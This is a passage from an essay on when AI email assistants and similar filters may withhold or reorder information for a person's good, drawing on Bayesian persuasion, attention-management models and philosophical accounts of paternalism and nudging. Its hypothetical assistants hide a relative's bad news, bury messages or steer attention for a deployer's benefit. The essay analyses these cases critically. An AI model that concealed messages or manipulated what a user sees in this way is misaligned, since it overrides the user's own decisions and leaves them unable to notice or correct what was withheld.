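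Withholding information can also settle a choice even when the person knows it is being withheld. The clinic could tell Ana that her result is ready but won't be released until Thursday. She would know what was missing and still couldn't act on it before then. A choice is settled when the person would have acted differently with the information and no longer can. If they also don't know that anything is missing, they can't object or look for it while there is still time.

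### Moving a judge who knows the rules

A well-known example from economics shows that Ana could know exactly how the assistant selects information, correct for it perfectly, and still do what the selection was meant to make her do.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants only to reach the right verdict and minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

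If he finds out nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If he removes all doubt, she convicts 30%. He does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven of the innocent ones. With a hundred defendants, the results are:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
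| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |
| Verdict | Convict | Acquit |

When the result points to guilt, the judge uses Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

chance of guilt = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

A one-half chance of guilt is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts 60 defendants out of a hundred, knowing that only 30 are guilty. If the investigation pointed to one more innocent person, the chance of guilt would be 30/61, just under half, and she would acquit everybody.

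The prosecutor reports nothing false, and the judge makes no mistake in her reasoning. Her beliefs are also right on average, because a 60% chance of putting the probability of guilt at 0.5 and a 40% chance of putting it at 0 average out to 0.3, where she started. Bayes's rule fixes that average, but the investigation determines how her beliefs spread around it. The prosecutor loses no convictions by convincing her that forty defendants are certainly innocent, since she would have acquitted them anyway. Doing so raises her suspicion of the other sixty exactly to the point where she convicts.

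The investigation doesn't make the judge right more often. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the investigation, she is right about 40 innocent and 30 guilty ones, which is again 70.

An email assistant could do something similar. Suppose 30 of Ana's hundred messages are worth opening, and she opens any message with at least a 50% chance of being worth it. The deployer earns money whenever she opens one. If the assistant stars those 30 messages and 30 others, she opens 60. She could know this rule and still open every starred message, because half of them are worth opening and she has no other information about them. The deployer would also be committed to the rule, as the example requires. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare their prosecutor to a school that chooses a coarse grading policy or an agency that chooses a procedure for scoring hospitals,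 and a deployer likewise sets a filter's rules before the messages arrive.

The prosecutor's plan works only if he controls everything the judge learns. If an unexpected witness came forward, he would have to report that too, even if it ruined his case. Someone who gets most of their information on a subject from one company has few other sources that, like that witness, could reveal what was left out. Miller (2022), in *Media Power Through Epistemic Funnels*, calls this position an *epistemic funnel* ("epistemic" means "related to knowledge"). Miller argues that the company can change what people in the funnel believe by heavily skewing which views reach them. This is a form of power over them because, unlike persuasion with good arguments, it undermines their ability to form justified beliefs. Most people use several sources, so if one leaves out a side of a dispute, the others usually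 supply it.

Miller is concerned with matters of unsettled opinion on which people ought to hear both sides, and few of Ana's messages are about those. But in one way her inbox restricts what she sees more than any newspaper could, because no rival publication carries her colleague's question. If the assistant holds the question back, the colleague has to phone her or walk over to her desk, and he will do that only if he suspects she hasn't seen it.

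### Why free information can't hurt a rational person

The investigation neither helped nor harmed the judge. This follows from I. J. Good's proof in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967) that looking at free evidence before deciding never lowers a rational person's expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 article by Hosiasson.

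Suppose Ana is deciding whether to go out to dinner and thinks there is a 30% chance that someone at work needs her tonight. Going out is worth 10 units if nobody needs her and −10 if somebody does. Staying in is worth 2 units either way. Then:

going out = (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 10) = 4 units

So she goes out. If a free message told her first whether anyone needed her, she would go out when nobody did and stay in when somebody did:

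deciding after the message = (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 2) = 7.6 units

The proof generalises this comparison. Without the message, Ana has to choose one plan for every case. With it, she can still follow that plan every time and expect the same 4 units, or she can switch when another plan is better. Switching only when it helps can't lower the average. If no message would make her switch, the information neither helps nor harms her. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to evidence that leaves a person uncertain, as most emails do.

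The theorem is about what Ana can expect before she looks. The message could still mislead her on a particular night, for instance if the client cancelled an hour after the colleague wrote it.

If Good's assumptions held for Ana, the assistant could never do her any good by hiding things. But Good assumes that the evidence is free, and reading isn't. The message about dinner raises her expected utility by 3.6 units, so if finding and reading it costs more than that in attention, she is better off not looking. Good also assumes that she revises her beliefs in the light of everything the evidence tells her, whereas a tired person with forty messages takes in only some of it. (The theorem also leaves out any distress that reading causes in itself, which matters for medical results.)

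This doesn't yet show that anyone should withhold messages from Ana. The assistant could show her everything and let her ignore what isn't worth the effort.

### A well-meaning sender and a busy reader

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022) ask in *Optimal Attention Management* whether a sender who wants only good decisions should ever withhold information from a reader who is free to ignore it. Their main example is a teacher preparing a student for an exam that someone else wrote. The right answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can answer with any number from −1 to 1, and he loses points equal to the square of the difference between his answer and the right one. If the right answer is 1 and he answers 0.5, he loses 0.25 points.

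The student's effort in learning is the squared distance between his old and new probabilities, multiplied by a number for how hard he finds it to concentrate. The teacher chooses what information to make available. The student knows how the teacher selects it and chooses how much to absorb. He weighs his score against his effort, but the teacher cares only about the score.

Full disclosure can fail here because some distinctions are worth more than others for the same effort. Telling a true question from a false one changes the student's answer by 2, while telling a true question from an uncertain one changes it by 1. Both take the same effort because each involves moving between two certainties. Since losses are squared, the distinction between true and false is worth four times as much. The student will learn it as long as the attention penalty is no higher than 2, but he stops picking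 out the uncertain questions once the penalty passes 0.5. If there were only two possible answers, there would be one distinction to learn, and the teacher should always disclose everything. With three, the student also chooses which distinctions to learn, and his choice may not be best for his score.

We can apply Lipnowski and colleagues' formulas to an exam with ninety questions, thirty of each kind. Suppose the attention cost is about 0.74. If the teacher discloses everything, the student learns only whether each question leans true or false, with the uncertain ones split between the two groups. He answers every question with either 2/3 or −2/3 and loses 20 points in total.

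Now suppose the teacher presents ten of the sixty true and false questions, five of each, as uncertain. The student knows that ten of the forty questions presented as uncertain aren't, but not which ten. Because that group is now a mixture, telling it apart from the others takes less effort, and learning all three groups is now just worth the effort. He gets the other fifty true and false questions exactly right and answers 0 to the forty. He loses one point on each of the ten disguised questions, for a total of 10 instead of 20.

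Lipnowski and colleagues call this *downplaying*. As attention gets costlier, the teacher has to downplay more to keep the student's attention, and eventually does better by *exaggerating*, which means presenting uncertain questions as true or false. For the ninety questions, the teacher's best policy is:

| Attention cost | What the teacher does | Points lost | Points lost with full disclosure |
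|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Discloses everything | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.86 | Presents some true and false questions as uncertain | 0 to 15 | 20 |
| 0.86 to 1.5 | Presents all uncertain questions as true (or all as false) | 15 | 20 |
| 1.5 to 2 | Presents some uncertain questions as true and the rest as false | 15 to 20 | 20 |
| Above 2 | Discloses nothing | 60 | 60 |

Downplaying leads to a few large mistakes, because the student answers 0 when the right answer is 1 or −1. Exaggerating leads to more mistakes but smaller ones. For example, when the teacher presents all the uncertain questions as true, the student answers 0.5 on sixty questions and loses a quarter of a point on each.

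The student's better score takes him more effort. With the effort parameter at 0.74, full disclosure loses him 20 points and takes effort worth about 15, a total of 35. Downplaying loses him only 10 points but takes effort worth about 33, a total of 43. Counting his effort, he was better off when the teacher told him everything. The same holds for any other numbers, because a student with all the information could always choose to learn exactly what the teacher's selection would have taught him. A version of Good's theorem therefore holds even when attention takes effort: extra information does no harm to someone who can ignore it without effort.

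Ignoring messages takes Ana effort, whereas the student spends none on choosing what to learn. Ana has to look at a message to find out that she needn't read it, and an alert interrupts her even if she dismisses it. A filter that sorts her messages for her can therefore leave her better off by her own judgment.

Her employer might want the teacher's kind of filter instead. If it judged the assistant by how well she handles requests, and not by how tired she is at six o'clock, it could select messages to get more attention from her than she would choose to give. It might sincerely believe this helps her do her job. It would also have to know her attention cost. If the student's attention cost were below 0.5, he would have got full marks by seeing everything, and the teacher would have lost him ten points by disguising ten questions.

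## What makes filtering paternalistic

An employer that sets up Ana's assistant to take up more of her attention may only want more work from her, which is selfish. If the employer sincerely believes that answering more messages will make her happier, many people would call it paternalistic, even though the filter and its effect on her day are the same. Philosophers disagree about how much the reason should matter, so a filter can be paternalistic under one definition but not another.

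### Four definitions

Gerald Dworkin gives a standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting Z when:

1. Z, or omitting it, interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X acts without Y's consent;
3. X acts only because X believes this will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

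Dworkin finds interference the hardest of these to define. His clear cases include lying and withholding information that a person has a right to have, so a filter can interfere with Ana without physically stopping her. But whether withholding something counts as interference then depends on what she has a right to know. Dworkin accepts that if the definition depends on moral questions like that, it isn't purely descriptive. He also distinguishes acting without someone's consent from acting against their wishes. People often don't know that a filter is operating, so Ana may neither agree nor refuse.

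Allen Buchanan proposed a wider definition in *Medical Paternalism* (1978), a paper about doctors who keep diagnoses from patients. He counted interference with a person's freedom of action or freedom of information, as well as deliberate misinformation, where the alleged justification is that person's own good. This definition covers filters directly. It doesn't require that Ana had a right to the message, and it doesn't mention consent. It also refers to the justification someone offers, which may not be their real motive. *Internal and External Paternalism* also defines interference broadly, but requires that the act be against the person's will, without their consent, or contrary or indifferent to their values.

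Seana Shiffrin's definition, from 2000, doesn't require the paternalist to be acting for anyone's good. As quoted by Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, it describes behaviour by A towards B that:

- aims to have, or avoid, an effect on B or on B's "sphere of legitimate agency", meaning the matters that are B's to decide;
- substitutes A's judgement or agency for B's;
- is directed at B's own interests or at matters legitimately within B's control;
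- rests on A's view that A's judgement or agency is, or is likely to be, in some respect better than B's.

Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, recounts two of Shiffrin's examples. A park ranger stops a climber from attempting a hard route because an accident would devastate the climber's spouse. At a conference, someone interrupts a questioner because he thinks he could put the question more eloquently. Neither acts for the good of the person he overrules, but Shiffrin thinks both insult that person in the way paternalists do. Begon reports that few philosophers share this intuition.

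On Jonathan Quong's 2011 account, paternalism is insulting because it rests on a low opinion of someone's abilities. A acts paternalistically towards B when A tries to improve B's welfare, good, happiness, needs, interests or values in some decision or situation, and does so because of a negative judgement about B's ability to handle it well, assuming that B has the relevant information. According to Begon, Quong has in mind B's practical reasoning, willpower and management of emotions. Noticing that B is ignorant of something through no fault of their own isn't a negative judgement in his sense.

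Quong's definition doesn't require interference, as one of Groll's examples shows. Fatima loves loud concerts, and her doctors have warned that she may lose her hearing. She can get to tonight's concert only in her friend Rob's car, so Rob hides his keys. Because the keys are his, it's unclear whether he has interfered with her liberty or autonomy, as Dworkin's definition requires. On Quong's definition, he has acted paternalistically if he doubts her ability to look after herself. Groll argues that competent adults have a right that no one else act solely or overridingly for their good without their authorisation. On this view, Rob wrongs Fatima even though the keys are his. If Groll is right, a company can't justify sorting Ana's mail for her own good merely by pointing out that it owns the software.

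### Four filters

Ana might encounter four filters. Her email provider moves scams and bulk advertising to a spam folder that she knows about and can open. An assistant hides her aunt's email saying that her uncle is gravely ill. Its deployer wanted to spare users distress, but Ana never asked for this. Her employer's filter blocks emails from recruiters so that staff won't leave. Finally, when her sister writes at three in the morning that she has accepted a job abroad, the assistant holds the message until Ana wakes at seven.

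| | Dworkin | Buchanan | Shiffrin | Quong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam folder | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden bad news | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the deployer doubts she can cope |
| Blocked recruiters | No | Only if the firm says it is for her good | Only if the firm thinks it judges better than she does | No |
| Message held overnight | Doubtful | Yes | Only if it overrides what she is known to want | No |

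The spam folder isn't paternalistic under any of these definitions because Ana accepts it and can look inside. If the provider deleted scams before she could read them, in order to protect her, that would probably be paternalistic under Buchanan's definition, since it would keep information from her for her own good. It wouldn't necessarily be paternalistic under Quong's, because a forged address hides who sent the email, and blocking it doesn't imply that Ana reasons badly.

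The deployer that hides the aunt's email interferes with information that Ana presumably has a right to, without her consent and for her good. It also substitutes its judgement for hers on a family matter. The case may not fit Quong's definition, because a deployer might think Ana would cope well and still want to spare her an unhappy afternoon. That would be presumptuous, but it wouldn't express a low opinion of her abilities.

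The employer's filter is meant to keep staff from leaving, so it is not paternalistic on Dworkin's or Quong's definition. If the employer tells staff that the filter protects them from distraction, it counts as paternalistic on Buchanan's definition, even if nobody in management believes that reason. Shiffrin's definition would apply more readily to a different message. If a journalist emailed Ana about her voluntary work at weekends, and the firm blocked the email because it thought she would express herself badly, the firm would resemble the man who interrupts at the conference. Although the recruiter filter is mostly not paternalistic, it may well be the worst of the four, because it damages Ana's prospects for somebody else's benefit.

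Much depends on whether the night message can wait. News of a job abroad can wait from three until seven, and Ana probably has no right to be woken for it. If her sister had written that their father was dying and there was still time to reach the hospital, a four-hour delay could stop Ana from seeing him again, and Dworkin's definition would apply. Quong's still wouldn't, because being asleep isn't a fault of reasoning, willpower or emotion. Whether Shiffrin's applies depends on whether the deployer is guessing what Ana would want or substituting its own judgment for hers. Begon mentions a doctor who fears that a patient will refuse surgery and operates before she regains consciousness. The doctor acts paternalistically even if the patient would have agreed, because he made the decision to avoid hearing hers. An assistant that holds an ordinary message until morning isn't trying to avoid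 a refusal.

### Mill's bridge

Most philosophers accept some interference for a person's own good. Even John Stuart Mill, a famous opponent of paternalism, wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that a passer-by may seize someone about to cross an unsafe bridge and turn him back if there is no time to warn him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a warning may not work because the two don't share a language. A soft paternalist would let the man cross if he still wants to once he understands the danger. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him even then. On the soft view, as Arneson puts it in *Paternalism* (1998), paternalism can be justified only when the person didn't choose the restricted action in a substantially voluntary way.

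A filter can act much like the passer-by. Suppose Ana gets an email, apparently from her bank, asking her to move her savings to a new account. The assistant holds the email and tells her that the sender's address is forged. If she replies that she knows and wants to read it anyway, perhaps because she is writing an article about scams, a soft paternalist would have the assistant show it to her. If the assistant still refused, to protect her savings, that would be hard paternalism.

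The bridge case is a poor model for hiding bad news, however, because the passer-by stops the man so that he can learn a fact he lacks. An assistant that hides the aunt's email keeps a fact from Ana and leaves her less able to make an informed choice about the weekend. Soft paternalism might justify a short delay if she were drunk or half asleep and likely to send a reply she would regret, but it can hardly justify keeping the news from her once she can think clearly.

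Soft paternalists also need to say how voluntary a choice must be for them to respect it. According to Begon, the philosopher Joel Feinberg listed several factors that make a choice less voluntary: coercion, ignorance of the relevant facts, a disturbed emotional state, mistaken reasoning and a lack of careful thought. Few decisions are free of all of them. People are usually a bit tired and rushed when they read email, so a strict standard could justify filtering it almost any evening. Some people also like making decisions impulsively and wouldn't want to be protected from doing so. Begon adds that a threshold may reflect mistrust of particular groups. A son who sets up his elderly father's phone might choose a stricter filter than he would tolerate himself, even though his father is no worse at spotting fraud.

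Other critics have the opposite worry, that soft paternalism permits any self-harm, however terrible, once the choice is voluntary enough. Both complaints are about how much soft paternalism depends on a single threshold of voluntariness. Soft paternalists may override a choice just below the threshold but not one just above it, even though the two barely differ. To build this into a filter, someone would have to set the threshold as a number and then estimate, from Ana's typing at eleven at night, whether her choice meets it.

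"Soft" paternalism sometimes also means what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *weak* paternalism, which interferes with people's means but not their ends. If Ana wants to finish a report by Friday, a weak paternalist could hold back her friends' messages until she finishes. A strong paternalist might decide that she cares too much about work and hold back her colleagues' messages instead.

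Dworkin also distinguishes pure from impure paternalism. Pure paternalism limits the freedom of only the people it protects, as when a rule forbids swimming without a lifeguard. Impure paternalism also limits the freedom of others, as when a ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers.

By this standard, much filtering is impure, because holding back a message affects its sender as well as its recipient. A fraudster whose email is blocked has no complaint, but Ana's aunt does, because she wanted to tell her niece something and may conclude from the silence that Ana doesn't care. Filtering can also be impure when it restricts some recipients to protect others. If a provider blocks a risky investment newsletter for all its users because a few would lose their savings, it also restricts careful readers, even though it may not doubt their judgement.

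### Whose motive counts

Dworkin, Shiffrin and Quong all refer to what the paternalist believes or judges. An assistant may not have beliefs about Ana's good in the sense they intend, so the deployer is the obvious place to look for a motive. If a clinic thinks patients panic and so tells its software to hold results until a doctor has called, the clinic's motive is clear enough.

Whether filtering is paternalistic is less clear when the software has learned to do it. Suppose a company trains its assistant on how users rate their mornings. People give low ratings to mornings with bad news, so the software learns to push bad news down the list. Nobody at the company meant to shield Ana from anything. On a strict reading of the motive conditions, this is not paternalism, but her aunt's email is as well hidden as if someone had meant to hide it.

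The company may only have been careless. But suppose it learns what the software does and leaves the ranking in place because happier mornings seem good for people. Its motive is then paternalistic, because Dworkin's definition covers omissions. A company that never checked what its software does would lack this motive, but that is a poor reason to excuse it.

Mixed motives are harder to classify. A clinic might hold back results partly to spare patients distress and partly to keep its phone lines free. Dworkin's definition requires the clinic to act *only* for the patients' good, so the second reason would mean the clinic isn't being paternalistic. Dworkin himself asks whether "only" is too strong. A more sensible definition would include any act for which the person's good is a major reason, though it would leave many borderline cases.

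Software can also act on motives it attributes to the recipient. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system called DAWN, which uses records of how people use their devices to infer what motivates them, then generates actions to help them. The paper lists paternalism among the system's risks and warns that AI outputs often sound authoritative, which masks subjective judgements. If such a system inferred that Ana was avoiding her family, it might hold back her aunt's email and present this as what she wanted. The paper suggests letting users edit the proposed actions or supply the initial idea themselves. This would help Ana only if the system showed her the proposal to hold back the email.

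A company might go further and design an AI to promote people's flourishing, meaning how well their lives go overall. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when such a system may resist what a user says they want, and who has the standing to define flourishing: individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or some combination of them. It leaves both questions open, and the second would remain even if everyone at the company had good motives.

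### Control and the last word

One way to avoid the puzzle about motives is to ask who has control. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the republican theory of freedom to AI. This theory, which draws heavily on the work of the philosopher Philip Pettit, holds that a person is unfree when someone more powerful can interfere with them at will and without answering for it, whether or not the interference ever happens. Ana would be in this position if a company could change what reached her whenever it liked, even if it always showed her what she wanted.

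Intentions still matter in this theory. Pettit counts interference as unjust only if it is "a more or less intentional attempt to worsen an agent's situation of choice". The software that accidentally learned to bury bad news wouldn't meet this description. But the company's unchecked power to leave it running, or to train it to bury something else, could still be a form of domination.

In *Technology paternalism*, Spiekermann and Pallas (2006) were also mainly concerned with control. They coined the title term when researchers expected computers to disappear into cars, homes and everyday objects. Most debate about such systems then concerned privacy and data security, but they worried that people might end up subject to machines that acted on their own. They asked how anyone could keep control in surroundings meant to be fully automated. One of their remedies was a general "right for the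 last word", which would let a person overrule the machine.

It is easy to see what this right would require of some machines. If a car won't start until its driver passes a breath test, the driver knows at once that the car is locked and can demand a way to override the lock. Whether he should have one is a separate question, since a drunk driver endangers other people. But when a filter hides her aunt's email, Ana doesn't know that it has done so, and a right to the last word is of little use to her unless she can also find out what the filter has held back.

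### Click-Gap

Facebook's attempt to make false news less visible is a useful test of whether paternalism is the right thing to look for. In April 2019 the company, now called Meta, introduced Click-Gap, a change to the algorithm that orders posts in each user's NewsFeed. As Donohue (2023) explains in *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, it compares the number of clicks a website gets from Facebook with the number it gets from elsewhere. In a hypothetical case, a newspaper might get 9,000 clicks from Facebook and 8,000 from elsewhere, a gap of 1,000, while a site that exists to spread rumours on Facebook might get 9,000 and 200, a gap of 8,800. Click-Gap would move the second site's posts lower in NewsFeed.

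The method never checks whether a story is true. Donohue thinks the gap is probably a reasonable guide to fake news, but she expects it to catch some good articles too. She also acknowledges that it may favour large newspapers over small independent ones.

In *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), Rubel, Castro and Pham classify Click-Gap as epistemic paternalism, which is roughly paternalism about what people come to believe. Their reasons are that the company made the change regardless of what it thought its users wanted, and that it did so solely because it judged that the change would or might leave them better informed. They also think the policy was justified, because everyone affected could reasonably endorse it.

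Donohue rejects the classification. She points out that these conditions leave out interference, so they also cover acts that aren't paternalistic. Nobody would call a driver paternalistic for stopping at a red light just to avoid hurting a pedestrian, but he meets the general version of both conditions if he doesn't care whether the pedestrian would prefer him to keep going.

She also doubts that Click-Gap meets the conditions. Meta probably had commercial reasons as well as a concern for its users, so it didn't act just to inform them. There is also some evidence that Meta adopted the change partly because its research suggested that users wanted it.

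But Donohue mainly objects to judging companies by this motive at all. She imagines an ethics committee advising a fictional company called MetaE. If Click-Gap is suspect because the company cares about its users' beliefs, the committee could remove the problem by giving MetaE the absurd advice to stop caring and make the same change purely for profit.

Defenders of the label can reply that avoiding paternalism was never the goal, and that justified paternalism is fine. Donohue answers that if the label has no bearing on whether an act is right, there was no point in applying it. This seems a little hasty, because a label can matter without settling whether an act is right. Someone who breaks a promise owes an explanation even if breaking it wasn't wrong. Her example is a stronger objection to the idea that a selfish motive makes an otherwise identical filter *less* objectionable, and she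 seems right about that.

Donohue proposes asking whose decision it is rather than what the motive is, an approach she adapts from Shiffrin. A mother may insist that her young son wear a coat in freezing weather. But she goes too far if she insists on a blue coat when he wants the red one, even if she thinks blue is good for him. Her legitimate agency covers whether he wears a coat but not normally its colour, though she might have to choose the colour if they are late for the doctor.

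She thinks the order of the NewsFeed belongs partly to Meta, partly to its users and partly to society. The order influences what a great many people believe. Users depend on Facebook for things they can't get elsewhere, and they helped to build what Meta keeps changing. She concludes that users have no complaint about Click-Gap itself but do have one about their lack of say over the ranking. She doubts that each user has a strict right to opt out of such changes, because opting out could defeat a measure against misinformation and the previous order was not morally special.

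Donohue offers these reasons only tentatively, and a full account of which decisions belong to whom would be hard to write. Begon notes that Shiffrin's work also lacks one. The question is easier to answer for most of Ana's inbox, though. A false story on Facebook can harm people who never read it if its readers pass it on, so other people have a stake in where it appears. But the email from Ana's aunt was addressed to Ana and is about her own family, and it is hard to think of anyone else who could claim a say in whether she reads it.

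### If something has to come first

A deployer can also defend itself by arguing that messages have to appear in some order, so it might as well be a good one. This defence doesn't depend on the deployer's motives or on whose decision it is. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the argument famous in their work on nudges. They define a nudge as a way of presenting choices that predictably changes what people do without removing any option or much changing the financial incentives. Their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts the healthy food at eye level.

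Applied to Ana's inbox, the argument goes like this:

1. Some message has to be at the top.
2. Whichever it is, she is more likely to answer it.
3. So any order influences her, including a random one.
4. An order that helps her is better than one that doesn't.
5. So nobody can reasonably object to choosing one that helps her.

This defence covers much less filtering than it seems to. Putting the colleague's question first is a nudge because it leaves every option open. Hiding the aunt's email without telling Ana is not a nudge, because in practice she can no longer choose to read it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many nudges aren't paternalistic on Dworkin's definition, because they don't interfere with anyone's liberty or autonomy. The entry suggests that Thaler and Sunstein could replace "paternalism" with "benevolence" without losing anything important.

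The step from 4 to 5 also needs more argument. A hospital has to treat patients in some order, but that doesn't entitle it to treat the richest first. An assistant likewise has to put Ana's messages in some order. It could use the order she has asked for, or sort them by deadline or by how calm each is likely to leave her. The last option relies on a view about how Ana ought to feel. Even if it helped her, she might reasonably object that nobody had asked whether she wanted to be calm.

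Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made a related reply in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010). They accepted that something always shapes people's choices, but thought it matters whether someone does so on purpose and by what means. They argued that pushing a person by means other than rational persuasion reduces her control over her own deliberation, even if it leaves her options unchanged. Her actions then partly reflect the tactics of whoever arranged the choice.

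In a 2016 passage quoted in *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025), Sunstein says that objecting to nudges in general is pointless because they are inevitable. But he rules out nudges with illicit ends, such as entrenching a government or helping powerful private groups, and says that officials must be transparent and avoid manipulation.

A test in Dworkin's entry makes the demand for transparency more precise. A nudge limits someone's autonomy if, once she knew about its influence, she would reject it and the nudge would stop working. If Ana learned that the assistant moved her colleague's question up because he needed an answer tonight, she would probably still answer it. If she learned that it put cheerful messages first to keep her calm, she might start reading from the bottom. Disclosure doesn't always weaken a nudge. The entry cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care in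 which a default worked just as well after people were told that someone had chosen it because defaults are usually effective.

Sunstein extends his argument to AI in *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024). He argues that AI systems could help consumers who lack information or who tend to make choices that hurt them later, such as buying a cheap appliance that is expensive to run. Because people care about different things, he wants such systems to preserve a high degree of freedom of choice. He also warns that self-interested companies could use them to exploit the same weaknesses, and that the AI may have biases of its own. A choice engine for refrigerators is easier to defend than an email filter, because the shopper has decided to buy a refrigerator and can look at others, while a person whose inbox is filtered may not have asked for any advice.

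Koralus argues that nudges aren't inevitable "in a substantive sense". Psychologists have found that rewording a choice sometimes changes what people pick, but he argues that large, reliable effects of this kind are hard to find, so for many choices several wordings will work about equally well. Influence also doesn't always come from a designer. Many old cities grew street by street without a plan, and it would be strange to call that urban planning just because people had to live somewhere. Sunstein can treat every arrangement as a nudge partly because he doubts the distinction between doing something and letting it happen. Koralus replies that a liberal government needs that distinction because there are many things it must leave alone.

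Koralus concedes, however, that some defaults have to stay, because asking people to decide everything explicitly would overwhelm them. That concession matters a lot for an inbox, because order affects which messages Ana reads far more than wording does. So the inevitability argument is stronger for ranking than for most of the examples he discusses, at least as far as step 3.

Koralus's deeper worry is scale. An employer that enrols its staff in a pension by default influences one decision, and the staff can find out about it from the paperwork. AI agents could frame thousands of decisions for each of millions of people, until what he calls "autocomplete for life" supplies people's priorities as well as the means of pursuing them. He thinks this would also damage people's ability to learn from one another, which depends on different people trying different things. If a company arranged everybody's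 messages around one idea of a good morning, fewer people would discover that they preferred another. His alternative is AI that asks people questions and helps them inquire for themselves.

Koralus's two lines of argument are in some tension. He mentions researchers who found no remaining evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If nudges are that weak, they are neither inevitable nor much of a threat. He could reply that an AI agent that knows a lot about one person might succeed where a cafeteria poster fails, but that is a prediction about future systems. Reordering the social media feeds mattered mainly because it kept posts out of sight. If email works the same way, Ana has less to fear from an assistant that puts cheerful messages first than from one that never shows her the sad ones.

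## Withholding information for a person's own good

Ana's clinic could have two reasons for holding back her biopsy notice until the doctor calls. The report may frighten her, or she may misread it. Pathologists describe unusual-looking cells as "atypical", which doesn't by itself mean cancer, and Ana could spend the afternoon believing that it does. Holding the notice back to spare her the fright is ordinary paternalism. If the clinic wants to prevent the mistake, its paternalism is epistemic, because it aims to give her better beliefs.

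Hiding bad news has few defenders, but epistemic paternalism has several, partly because respectable institutions already practise it.

### Keeping evidence from a jury

Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in "Epistemic Paternalism: Communication Control in Law and Society" (1991). He considered the plausible principle that someone who controls the evidence another person will use to answer a question should, from a purely epistemic point of view, share all the relevant evidence they can easily provide. American judges regularly break this principle by keeping hearsay, and often a defendant's past crimes, from jurors because they expect such evidence to mislead. Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, quotes Goldman's comparison with parents who keep dangerous toys away from their children.

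A perfectly rational juror wouldn't need this protection, because more evidence wouldn't make her decisions worse on average. The case for excluding evidence depends on jurors giving it the wrong weight. Suppose the other evidence makes a defendant 40% likely to be guilty, and guilty defendants are one and a half times as likely as innocent ones to have a previous conviction. Learning of a conviction should raise the probability of guilt to 50%, because the odds go from 2:3 to 3:3. A juror who reacts as if previous convictions were six times as common among the guilty as among the innocent ends up at 80%, or odds of 12:3. If the judge keeps the conviction from her, the juror stays at 40%, which is 10 points too low instead of 30 points too high.

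The judge could also tell jurors about the conviction and warn them not to make too much of it. Exclusion is the better policy only if such warnings don't work well enough. Similarly, Ana's clinic could send her the report at two o'clock with a sentence under the word "atypical" explaining what it means. Some patients would still panic, but the clinic needs some reason to think that explaining fails before it can use the same argument as the courts.

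Goldman himself pointed out another difference between the jury and Ana. According to Pritchard, the main beneficiaries of accurate verdicts are defendants, not jurors. A juror who isn't told about a conviction may be annoyed to learn of it afterwards, but the defendant is the one who could go to prison. The juror is also answering a question set by the court, whereas Ana is finding out about her own body and may have several questions.

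### When is it justified?

Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) gives the fullest defence of withholding information for a person's own good in *Epistemic Paternalism*. He starts from the fact that people are prone to bias and overestimate how well they reason. We can see why other people should use reasoning aids or take advice, but tend not to see why we should. If a helper must get our agreement first, those of us who need help will often refuse it. So he thinks others are sometimes justified in helping us without asking.

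On his definition, a practice is epistemically paternalistic when it:

1. interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit;
2. does so without consulting them about whether to interfere in that way;
3. does so, perhaps among other purposes, to make them epistemically better off.

The clinic meets all three conditions if it holds Ana's notice so that she won't misread it. If it only wants to spare her distress, it fails the third, because it is keeping her ignorant to do so.

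Ahlstrom-Vij places two restrictions on when the practice is justified. The interferer must have good reason to think that everyone affected will probably benefit epistemically. There must also be no non-epistemic reason against interfering, a requirement he calls *alignment*. He prefers alignment to weighing epistemic gains against other losses because it is often unclear how to compare the two.

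A clinic that withholds every biopsy report would struggle to meet either restriction. Its patients may include a retired pathologist and a woman having her fourth biopsy for the same harmless condition, who will not misread their reports. Some patients will also lose something practical, such as the chance to arrange for a sister to be there when the doctor calls.

Even for Ana, holding the notice does less to prevent false beliefs than it seems to. The doctor will call at five and explain the report whether or not she has read it, so unless a bad first impression lasts, she will believe the same things after the call either way. Holding the notice only affects the three hours before then. If she would have misread the report, she is uninformed during that time rather than misinformed, but if she would have read it correctly, she is worse informed.

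Overconfidence doesn't justify the policy either. It gives the clinic a reason to doubt Ana if she says she never misreads medical reports, but not if she says she would rather be alone when she finds out.

### A dilemma about the value of better beliefs

In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock asks why improving someone's beliefs should justify interfering with them. She considers two answers and thinks both lead to problems.

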